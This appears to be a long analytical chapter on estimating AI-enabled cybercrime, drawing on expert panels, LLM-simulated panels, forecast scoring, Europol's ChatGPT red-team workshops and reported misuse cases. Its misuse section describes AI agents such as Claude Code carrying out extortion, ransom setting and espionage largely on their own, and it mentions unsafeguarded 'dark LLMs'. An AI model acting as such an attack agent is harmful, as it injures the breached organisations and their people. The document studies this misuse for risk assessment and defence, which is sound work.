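Researchers can't run a trial like Active Site's on cybercrime as a whole, because they can't randomly assign ransomware gangs to work with or without AI. They can test single skills, but the damage also depends on how many gangs attack, how often they try and how much each victim loses. In December 2025, a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI published estimates of all of these (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack, with estimates of how AI would change each part of them.

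### Splitting an attack into parts

Each model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

An invented example shows how AI can change the result without changing every part.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7% |
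| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Expected yearly damage** | **$10 million** | **$21 million** |

Attempts rise by 50% and the success rate by 40%, so the damage more than doubles (1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1). An expert who had to guess the total directly might not expect two modest changes to have such a large combined effect. Splitting the estimate also shows where experts disagree. One who thinks AI will attract new gangs and another who thinks it will make existing gangs faster could give the same total for different reasons. But errors also multiply, so an expert who is 50% too high on all four numbers will overestimate the damage about fivefold.

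The nine attacks range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing weapons designs. The team favoured attacks that have been common in the past. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, arguing that new kinds of attack would probably make up little of the risk over the next 12 months. This is a reasonable assumption for one year, since many of Europol's correct forecasts described crimes already under way. However, the models can't be used to predict crimes that aren't on the list.

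The most detailed model covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. The team first estimated the damage without AI, using police, industry and news reports. They assumed ten gangs of about ten people each, 200 attempts per gang each year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. This gives roughly $102 million in damage a year.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of each step, because the attacker has to complete all of them.

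| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Get into the firm's network | 60% |
| Run malicious code there | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Move to other computers | 65% |
| Lock the data and block recovery | 80% |
| Four easier steps, combined | About 59% |
| **Whole attack** | **6.4%** |

If AI made each of the first five steps a tenth more likely to succeed, the whole attack's chance of success would rise by 61%, to about 10%, although no single step's chance would rise by more than eight percentage points.

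Getting the firm running again costs about $650,000, which is most of the damage. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because the team assumed that 30% of victims pay, at $550,000 each.

These starting figures are uncertain even before accounting for AI. The team estimated that there were between one and 40 gangs, and that range alone would move the total from about $10 million to $410 million. As a check, the team calculated that each gang would earn $2.1 million in ransoms under the model, or about $210,000 per member before costs, which it considered plausible.

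The team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers. Murray and colleagues report in the companion paper that they secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is a good result, but the test involved only one person and three planted errors.

### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

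To estimate the effect of AI on the ransomware model, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, a relative of the Delphi panel whose name stands for its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material and makes a first set of estimates alone, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons. In this study they met in an online workshop, where superforecasters led the discussion.
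3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second set of estimates in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

Experts are less anonymous in the discussion than in a Delphi panel, but one who has misread a question can find out immediately. Because the second round is private, experts can also disagree with the most forceful speaker without saying so in front of the group.

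For every quantity, experts following the protocol give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. In many other surveys, experts give a range that they are 90% sure of, and people tend to make these ranges much too narrow. Having experts choose the limits first and then judge how likely they are to contain the truth is meant to reduce this overconfidence.

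The ranges then need converting before anyone can compare them. Suppose an expert says that an attack has a chance of success between 5% and 15%, with a best guess of 8%, and is 60% confident in the range. A simple way to turn this into an 80% range is to stretch each side by 80/60:

lower limit = 8 − (8 − 5) × 80/60 = 4%

upper limit = 8 + (15 − 8) × 80/60 ≈ 17%

Murray and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They fitted probability curves to each expert's answers, one for each part of the attack. A computer then repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. Drawing all the values from the same expert matters because someone who expects AI to attract more gangs may also expect each gang to attack more often.

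This procedure gives extreme answers more weight than the median used in a typical Delphi panel. If eight experts expected damage of $100 million and the ninth expected $2 billion, the median would be $100 million but the average would be about $311 million.

### What the nine experts concluded

Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten parts of the attack at five levels of AI ability. The team defined each level by the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve in one of two hacking tests. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies or projects had offered rewards. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a gang would be to get into a firm's network with an AI system that could solve every puzzle up to a certain difficulty.

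The panel expected AI to increase the total damage, and to increase it more as the systems solved harder tasks. Its average estimate was higher than three quarters of the simulated results because a minority of very large values pulled it up.

The experts disagreed most about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of gangs and attempts. This is partly because success rates can't exceed 100%, so a step that already succeeds 80% of the time can improve by at most a quarter, while a gang might attack twice or ten times as often.

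The experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs by supplying technical skill. Others replied that the main obstacle is gaining the trust of groups that rent out ransomware, citing LockBit, which had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Those who expected AI to increase the number of attempted attacks pointed out that finding flaws and writing attack code take up much of a gang's time. Sceptics doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often if that drew police attention.

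The experts disagreed most on a few probabilities, including the probability that AI would persuade more victims to pay. The hacking tests provide little evidence on this, because an AI system can be excellent at breaking into computers without being a good negotiator. Several experts also thought that payment depends mainly on company policy. A panel that included people who negotiate ransoms or handle insurance claims might have had more evidence.

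A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently having ignored that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability on one question. Each of the nine experts supplies about 11% of the simulated results, so one misunderstanding can noticeably change the total. The work was also demanding. One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, according to the companion paper by Murray and colleagues.

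The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the average, and 0 would mean no relation. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. A low score doesn't prove overconfidence, since the outlier may be right, but some experts evidently paid much more attention than others to their colleagues' disagreement with them.

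### Language models in place of experts

Repeating this work for the other eight attacks would have required hundreds more estimates from people who are hard to recruit, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead. They gave the model five descriptions of experts to imitate, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and asked for estimates and reasons from each. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

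Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these estimates together, the gap in the total was much larger, in some cases more than tenfold. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less damage from an AI system that could solve harder tasks than from a weaker one, although they were told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

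In the simulated estimates, the best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine attacks, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered expected damage in the other two, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers. This is possible, but part of the decrease came from how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty.

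The ransomware figures show how this can happen. For quantities, the team used a curve with an average of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of gangs is most likely ten but could be anywhere from one to 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps ten as the most likely value but narrows the range to between six and 14, the average falls to ten. This lowers the expected damage by about a quarter, even though the simulated expert's output doesn't mention AI deterring any gangs.

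Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers to make decisions and say that the results aren't forecasts. The direction of the main result is more believable than its size, and the apparent benefits of AI for defenders in two of the nine attacks deserve little trust.

### Testing simulated experts on known answers

A later project examined whether simulated experts should be used at all. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave language models every role in a Delphi panel, including the mediator who summarises the answers between rounds. Fritz had also worked on the SaferAI models, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

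Their first test used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking test (Cybench, BountyBench or CyberGym), showed the simulated panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. For the two leading models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

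In the second test, Lorenz and Fritz removed information to see whether the estimates got worse, as they should if the panel was using it. Without the names of the agents and the test, the correlation for Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Restoring the agents' names brought most of the improvement, while describing the test made little difference. The simulated experts did well largely because they knew which AI systems were strong. This knowledge is less useful for predicting how often a ransomware gang will attack than for predicting a test score, because there is no list of similar gangs with accurate figures.

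The first test supports using language models as estimators. However, it also used only one round, so it could not show whether they benefit from the feedback that distinguishes a Delphi panel from a plain average.

The third test repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, a SaferAI study from March 2025, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by five percentage points on average, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's agreement with the first panel is weak evidence of accuracy, because at least one of the panels must have been wrong by at least eight points on average.

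In the December ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were again close to the human experts', but their counts were not. One large gap arose because the instructions gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, although the question was about the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ambiguous question and reran it, which would have taken weeks with a human panel, and GPT-5.1's estimates were then within 6% of the human median.

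The third comparison was with a study of melting ice sheets and sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120.

Simulated panels are least reliable as a guide to uncertainty. In the tests with known answers, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Agreement among the simulated experts also means little. On the ransomware questions, giving the same model different expert descriptions produced first estimates only 2.4 percentage points apart, and feedback between rounds reduced the gap to 0.5 points. When different models received the same description, the gap was 4.8 points and hardly shrank.

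Averaging helps much less when errors are shared. If *n* experts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then

variance of the average = variance of one expert × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging the estimates of five experts makes the typical error 55% smaller than one expert's if their errors are unrelated, but only 4% smaller if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. When one language model answers from five descriptions, its errors are probably closer to the second case, so an organiser would learn more by asking several different models.

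### The Delphi panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent exercise, surveyed 272 human experts between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, extending far beyond crime, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

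For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take sensible, affordable precautions. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy.

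If nothing changed, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The average for the category that includes cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, but that category also covers biological and autonomous weapons, so the panel gave no separate figure for cyberattacks.

These figures are averages, and when most experts think an event is unlikely, a minority with high estimates can raise the average a lot. If nine in ten experts gave a risk 1% and the rest gave it 50%, the average would be 5.9%. An average above 5% for every risk therefore doesn't mean that most experts put every risk above 5%.

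The 24 estimates also can't be combined into a reliable probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. They show only that this probability is at least as high as the largest single estimate, which is 12% with precautions. Saeri and colleagues point out that they didn't ask for the combined probability and that the risks are probably linked. A single disaster could count under several headings, such as cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. Treating the risks as independent could therefore be misleading. For example, if each had a 5% chance, the calculation would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe.

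Experts may also have had different events in mind. Someone who adds up five years of AI-assisted fraud worldwide will reach $100 billion much sooner than someone who pictures one devastating attack. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the level below "catastrophic" ends at $10 billion. The organisers raised the threshold for the top level after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

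Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting and that people who volunteer for such a study may worry more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people they could track from invitation to completion, 20% took part. Lugar also selected his specialists for their knowledge of a danger, and their estimates for terrorist attacks now look too high. The estimates from Saeri's experts may be too high as well, although nobody can tell before 2030.

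Adding more respondents would not remove such a bias. A September 2026 survey reached over 100 national security practitioners. If they had been a random sample of their profession, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about ten percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error, but not for a mistake that most of the profession shares.

### Estimates that reality can't easily contradict

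In principle, numbers make a risk model easier to correct, as Murray and colleagues argue in the companion paper. They say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures didn't change, this would be strong evidence against the model. However, their own estimates would be hard to test in this way.

The estimates assume that every gang in the model has full use of an AI system of a given ability and that defenders do nothing new in response. If damage did not rise, the experts might have been wrong about AI, gangs might have been slow to adopt it, or firms might have improved their defences. The estimates for "current" AI also describe systems that are now more than a year old.

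The ransomware model also covers only a small share of worldwide ransom payments. Its ten gangs would collect about $21 million a year, while Murray and colleagues cite a worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. If AI doubled those gangs' income and affected nobody else, the worldwide total would rise by less than 3%. Ordinary yearly changes are much larger. In one industry survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average payment halved between 2024 and 2025.

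The 272-expert study's forecasts run to 2030, but its two scenarios make them hard to score. Governments will have taken some precautions by then, and someone will have to judge whether these were the "pragmatic" ones the experts had in mind. Even a clear outcome might reveal little about the forecasts' accuracy, since 24 independent risks, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, would still leave a 29% chance of none.

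### A 4% forecast that came out right

RAND collects forecasts from a large online crowd, which gave a 4% chance that a state would use AI to carry out a disruptive cyberattack before July 2026. State hackers had used AI agents to spy by then, but no disruptive AI cyberattack by a state is on record.

The crowd therefore gets an excellent Brier score, though almost anyone who doubted that the attack would happen also did well.

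| Forecast | Score if no attack occurs | Score if an attack occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As with Lugar's nuclear question, one period without an attack is weak evidence. The absence of an attack was only 1.2 times as likely under the crowd's 4% forecast as under a more worried forecaster's 20%. The evidence would favour the crowd by 20 to 1 only after about 17 unrelated questions like this, all without an attack.

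A single attack would have been much more informative, because it would have been five times as likely under the 20% forecast as under the 4% one. But it would not have proved the crowd wrong, since events with a 4% chance should happen once in 25 times.

The answer also depends on what becomes public. A government may hide a successful attack on its systems, and investigators may not discover until much later that the attackers used AI, so organisers who settle a question on the promised date may get it wrong.

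### The forecast for FBI losses in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI specialists repeatedly over several years, expects internet crime losses reported to the FBI to total $25 billion to $31 billion for 2026, up from nearly $21 billion for 2025. This forecast will be easier to check, since the FBI will probably publish the total in the spring of 2027.

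A total of, say, $27 billion would make the forecast a success, but a person who knew nothing about AI could have made it too. Reported losses were $12.5 billion in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Three crude rules all give a figure within the panel's range:

| Rule | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the same amount as in 2025 | $25.2 billion |
| Grow at the 2025 rate (26%) | $26.3 billion |
| Grow at the 2024 rate (33%) | $27.8 billion |

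The specialists would have to predict more accurately than such rules over several years or questions to show that their knowledge had helped. A total outside the range would be more surprising, but the cause might be a change in how many victims reported their losses rather than AI.

The total is also a poor measure of AI-enabled crime. The FBI linked only about 4% of the 2025 total, or $893 million, to AI. If AI-linked losses tripled in 2026 and all other losses stayed the same, the total would rise by less than $2 billion, to about $22.7 billion, and the panel's forecast would be too high. A forecast of AI-linked losses would be a better test, although it would still depend on victims noticing that the criminals had used AI.

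## Practitioners playing the criminal, and what criminals did with AI agents

Practitioners who red-team a system get results the same day, while forecasters may wait years for usable crime figures. Europol ran an early exercise of this kind with ChatGPT and published the results in March 2023. There is now enough evidence of how criminals use AI, including AI agents, to check what Europol's experts expected.

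### From a simulated crime to an automated test

The UK's AI Security Institute starts by choosing kinds of crime and looking for the stages where AI could help an offender most, for example to reach more victims. It is particularly concerned about three abilities: AI systems can produce realistic audio, images and video, they can plan an attack and adapt it using web searches, and agents may be able to keep a large criminal operation going without human supervision. Government specialists in national security and serious crime advise on the work.

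Subject experts then play criminals. The institute uses these sessions to judge how much the AI system's answers would help a real offender and to design its automated tests.

An invented example shows why testing needs both practitioners and automated tasks. A former fraud investigator spends an afternoon posing as a landlord and using an AI system to advertise a flat that doesn't exist. The system's advert is no better than one the investigator could have written, but the system also answers 40 applicants at once and keeps track of what it has told each one, which no lone fraudster could do. The team then builds an automated task with 40 simulated applicants and runs it hundreds of times on every new model. Without the investigator's session, the team might have tested only the advert.

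But the automated version repeats one person's plan, so it won't reveal a better plan that a newer model makes possible. The experts therefore have to come back from time to time. The institute also analyses anonymised, openly available records of how people use AI systems, which can reveal kinds of misuse that its experts didn't think of.

The institute's description of this work doesn't list the crimes its experts attempted or say how often they succeeded, so outsiders can't compare the results with later crimes. Europol did publish such a list.

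### Europol's workshops on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Europol's Innovation Lab soon organised several workshops on how criminals might use it. The participants were Europol staff who worked on organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism, operational analysis and information technology. As investigators and analysts, they knew offenders' methods mostly from cases known to the police. Europol published a public account, *ChatGPT* (2023), on 27 March and kept a longer version for police forces.

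eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* describes how the experts in the sessions gave the chatbot potentially criminal tasks to see how it behaved. They used the version based on GPT-3.5 and found that it could help people learn about crimes ranging from burglary to terrorism and child sexual abuse. When OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 that March, Europol rechecked the same uses. All of them still worked, and some of the answers were more advanced.

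Europol acknowledged that everything ChatGPT told its experts was already freely available online. It still thought the chatbot would help criminals, because they could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps instead of searching for and summarising the material themselves. Nobody attempted the same tasks with only a search engine, so this claim of uplift rests on the experts' judgement.

The experts expected criminals to use language models to write convincing phishing emails, imitate specific people, create fake social media support for investment scams and mass-produce propaganda. They thought people without technical knowledge would be able to make basic malware, and that skilled offenders might "refine or even automate" sophisticated attacks. Europol also warned that criminals could later combine chatbots with deepfakes, and that "dark LLMs", language models without safeguards,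 might become a key criminal business model.

Europol gave no deadlines, probabilities or ranking. It also noted that criminals had started using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so some forecasts described things that were already happening.

### Crimes in which agents did most of the work

In August 2025, Anthropic reported the first well-documented case of a criminal using an agent throughout an extortion campaign. The offender used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The agent helped break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much ransom to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

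A month later, Anthropic detected an espionage operation, which it described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own. The Hacker News (2025) reports that only some of the intrusions succeeded.

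The 80% to 90% is Anthropic's estimate of the agent's share of the work, and doesn't measure uplift. It does suggest how much labour an agent could save. If attacking one target takes a person ten hours, and an agent does 80% to 90% of the work, the person spends one or two hours on each target and can attack five to ten times as many in the same time. The number of successful attacks rises by as much only if the agent is as good as the person it replaces and there are enough suitable targets.

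Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how widely such methods have spread:

| Offender | Targets | What AI agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran much of the phishing, and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
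| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | About 200 customers of one software company | Nearly all of the work |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown software flaws, even while the group was away |
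| French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Looked for ways in and checked one another's findings |

The activist's campaign is probably the clearest example of what one person can now do. The activist stole data from European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, then built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

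People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Anthropic adds that greater AI autonomy doesn't necessarily make an operation more harmful, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. The attacks relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting software that the victims hadn't updated.

CyberScoop's summary of the findings, that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals, is more general than the cases can support. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". It also sees only the misuse of its own models that it catches.

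AI use was more modest in a broader sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% used Claude Code, but mostly to prepare attacks. Two thirds of the accounts were used to seek help developing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) were used to move between computers inside a victim's network.

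The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of this increase. They included only accounts they had enough detail on, which may have skewed the sample towards more active offenders.

In their analysis, the Chinese espionage group received the highest possible risk score, 100, although it used 30 attack techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts did. The group was dangerous because its agent could carry out one technique after another and decide what to do next. Test designers would miss this ability if they asked a model about each step separately.

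### What ordinary offenders say to each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what offenders themselves said about AI. They used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, where offenders trade tools, swap advice and boast. A keyword search found 97,895 AI-related discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. The researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

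Forum members were very interested in AI but had changed their methods little. People who could already program used it to save time, mostly on ordinary coding. Beginners got little from it because they couldn't recognise or fix its mistakes, and free or cheap ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw, and almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services.

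AI had made more difference to schemes that earn very little per attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, write e-books and run social media bots. Some also used it in romance scams. In early 2025, one member described answering messages in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video calls with a fake face. But even these schemes needed a lot of human work, and users complained that growing competition was cutting their profits.

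The researchers later extended the collection to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 discussions. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Some used agents, mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. Many members finished software with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

These findings and Anthropic's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 10,000 offenders use AI, and 50 of them each use agents to attack 40 organisations a year. A company that publishes its 12 most striking cases may describe only people from that group of 50. Someone who reads the forums will mostly see posts by the other 9,950 and conclude that agents hardly matter. Yet the 50 would carry out 2,000 attacks a year, so a method that few offenders use can still affect many victims.

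Hughes and colleagues also studied only forums that anyone can join, which leaves out invitation-only groups and state hackers, and successful offenders may keep their methods to themselves. They reply that a method that worked well would normally lead to guides, paid services and imitators on the forums, and they found few signs of these. This is a good argument about methods that many people could use, but it is weaker for a small group that profits from keeping a method secret.

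Participants in the March 2025 workshop that Lawal and Jones describe reported, by contrast, that romance scammers were using language models to test phrasings and to talk with several victims at once in different languages. They also said that criminal techniques were spreading quickly across forums. The workshop drew on individual cases and specialised studies, such as research on child abuse forums, so it can't show how common these practices are among offenders generally.

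### How Europol's experts did

| Forecast from March 2023 | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Convincing phishing and fraud messages | Hit, but already under way in 2023 |
| Imitation of a particular person's writing | Partial hit, as the best-known cases used faked voices and video |
| Fake social media support for scams | Hit, building on existing bot networks |
| Mass-produced propaganda | Hit, though often with few readers |
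| Malware made by people without technical knowledge | Some cases, but most beginners gained little |
| Skilled offenders automate complex attacks | Hit |
| Chatbots combined with deepfakes | Hit, mainly in fraud |
| Language models without safeguards become a key criminal business | Mostly a false alarm |

Five of the eight forecasts clearly came true, but four of those described practices that criminals or propagandists had already begun in some form. The most impressive forecast was that complex attacks would be automated, because no such case was publicly known in March 2023.

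Propaganda is an example of why an evaluator's definition of success matters. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Europol's experts were right that AI would make such propaganda cheap to produce, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

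Europol's forecast about beginners and malware is harder to score. In 2024, a Japanese court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used AI chatbots to create malware, so a beginner can do it, as the experts said. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners were succeeding this way, and the French-speaking activist who built a custom scanning tool may already have been a capable programmer.

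The experts were right that people would sell chatbots without safeguards, but these did not become a major criminal business. Several appeared on the forums in 2023, and interest in them fell from early 2024. The apparent developers of one wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Instead, a trade grew in stolen access to mainstream models. Criminals steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services, then sell them or use them to run attacks at the victim's expense. Europol's public account contained no prediction of this trade.

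The Europol report also left out AI-generated sexual images, although it mentioned both deepfakes and child sexual abuse. Within about three months after it was published, someone on one of the forums was offering to make fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each. The chatbot that Europol's experts tested produced only text, which probably explains the omission. The longer version for police may have covered the subject.

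### Text or agents

Europol's experts predicted automation but didn't describe agents. In nearly all of their examples, a person asked for text or code and then used it. Europol mentioned automating sophisticated attacks in part of one sentence and didn't explain what the AI system would do by itself. The experts deserve some credit for predicting the direction of change, but tests based on their examples would have measured only how well a model writes text and code.

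They had little chance to do better with the method they used, because a red team tests an existing system. On 30 March 2023, three days after Europol published its findings, a developer released Auto-GPT, a free program that had GPT-4 break a goal into tasks and attempt them one by one. It often got stuck, but it made the idea of an agent widely known. To anticipate agents, the organisers would have had to ask another question, such as which steps people were doing by hand that a future system might do for them.

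Europol's experts could see which requests to ChatGPT produced something useful, which gave them an advantage over people who only imagine crimes. Similarly, students who acted out conflicts forecast them better than experts who only thought about the roles. Seeing the results made Europol's experts reliable on what ChatGPT could already do, but they were less reliable on which uses criminals would find worth the effort.

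### Why one success says little about how many crimes will follow

The number of crimes depends on several things that a red team doesn't observe:

crimes per year = offenders able to use the method × share who choose it × attempts per offender × chance of success

Suppose a red-teamer succeeds in eight out of ten attempts at a new fraud. Suppose also that 5,000 offenders could use the method but would succeed only 30% of the time, because they are less skilled. If 1% of them choose it and make 20 attempts each a year, they will commit 300 successful frauds. If 20% choose it, they will commit 6,000. The red team's result would be the same in both cases.

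Offenders may ignore a method that works because an older one is easier. Hughes and colleagues compare laboratory demonstrations of AI crime with Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. Researchers have known about it since 2014, but it is so complicated that criminals rarely use it.

Software flaws give a rough idea of how wide the gap can be between attacks that are possible and attacks that happen. Each recorded flaw in effect demonstrates that someone could attack a program. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November.

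By late July, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A researcher at the security company VulnCheck said AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

Even a steady share wouldn't mean a steady danger, though, because the total number of flaws can grow. If attackers exploit 1% of flaws, they use 500 when there are 50,000 and 1,000 when there are 100,000.

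Exploited flaws seem to have increased in 2026, but more slowly than published ones. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, so the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, a rise of two thirds.

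Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws, shows 674 additions in eight months. The site warns against dividing that number by the number of recorded flaws, because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total even if the software hasn't changed. So a share such as 1% is useful as an order of magnitude, but small changes in it mean little.

The number of known attacks also depends on who is watching. In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records program in seven countries, according to the security researcher Jacob Baines (2026) in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*. Attackers started using newly published flaws against the decoys within a day. Over 23 days, VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks, which used eight different flaws, none of them on the US government's list.

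Software flaws are an imperfect comparison for AI misuse, because a software maker can usually fix a flaw once it is published. If a red team finds a model useful for romance scams, there may be nothing so specific to fix, so criminals may have longer to take up the method. A registered flaw has also normally been through some checking, whereas anyone can announce a successful attack. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck often finds fake AI-written attack programs online, and that many supposed demonstrations contain no attack code. An organiser should therefore have someone else repeat a red team's success before treating it as evidence.

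### The case for early demonstrations

Evaluators can reply that they need to know what is possible before it becomes common. By the time police can count a new crime, it has many victims, and it may take months to build a test and improve a model's safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic described how the Chinese espionage group used agents. By September 2026, it reported that the method had spread to every kind of offender it had investigated, partly because anyone could download similar tools. A company that had waited for reliable crime figures would have lost most of a year.

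Guru and colleagues follow the same reasoning in their risk score, which adds separate ratings for the offender, the AI system's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Many traditional formulas multiply such ratings. Suppose an offender with clear criminal intent rates 9 out of 10, the model's help with working malware rates 8, and the harm rates 0 because there is no known victim. Multiplying gives 0 despite the intent and the malware, while adding gives 17 out of 30. The researchers say their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

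Testing a method can also be worthwhile when criminals are unlikely to adopt it. A £100,000 test that would prevent £20 million in losses if the crime became common is worth paying for when the chance of that happening exceeds 0.5%. Attackers had exploited roughly 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and a 1% chance would be enough to justify the test.

This argument works well for one demonstration at a time. But suppose red teams have demonstrated 100 methods, evaluators can test only ten, and criminals will eventually adopt two. Ten methods chosen at random will include, on average, 0.2 of the two that criminals adopt. To choose better, evaluators need to know what offenders already earn, what the new method would cost them and how they would collect the money. A red team could supply some of this if its members knew both the technique and the criminal business, and if the organisers asked them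 whether a real offender would bother to use the method.

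## Choosing the experts for an AI misuse evaluation

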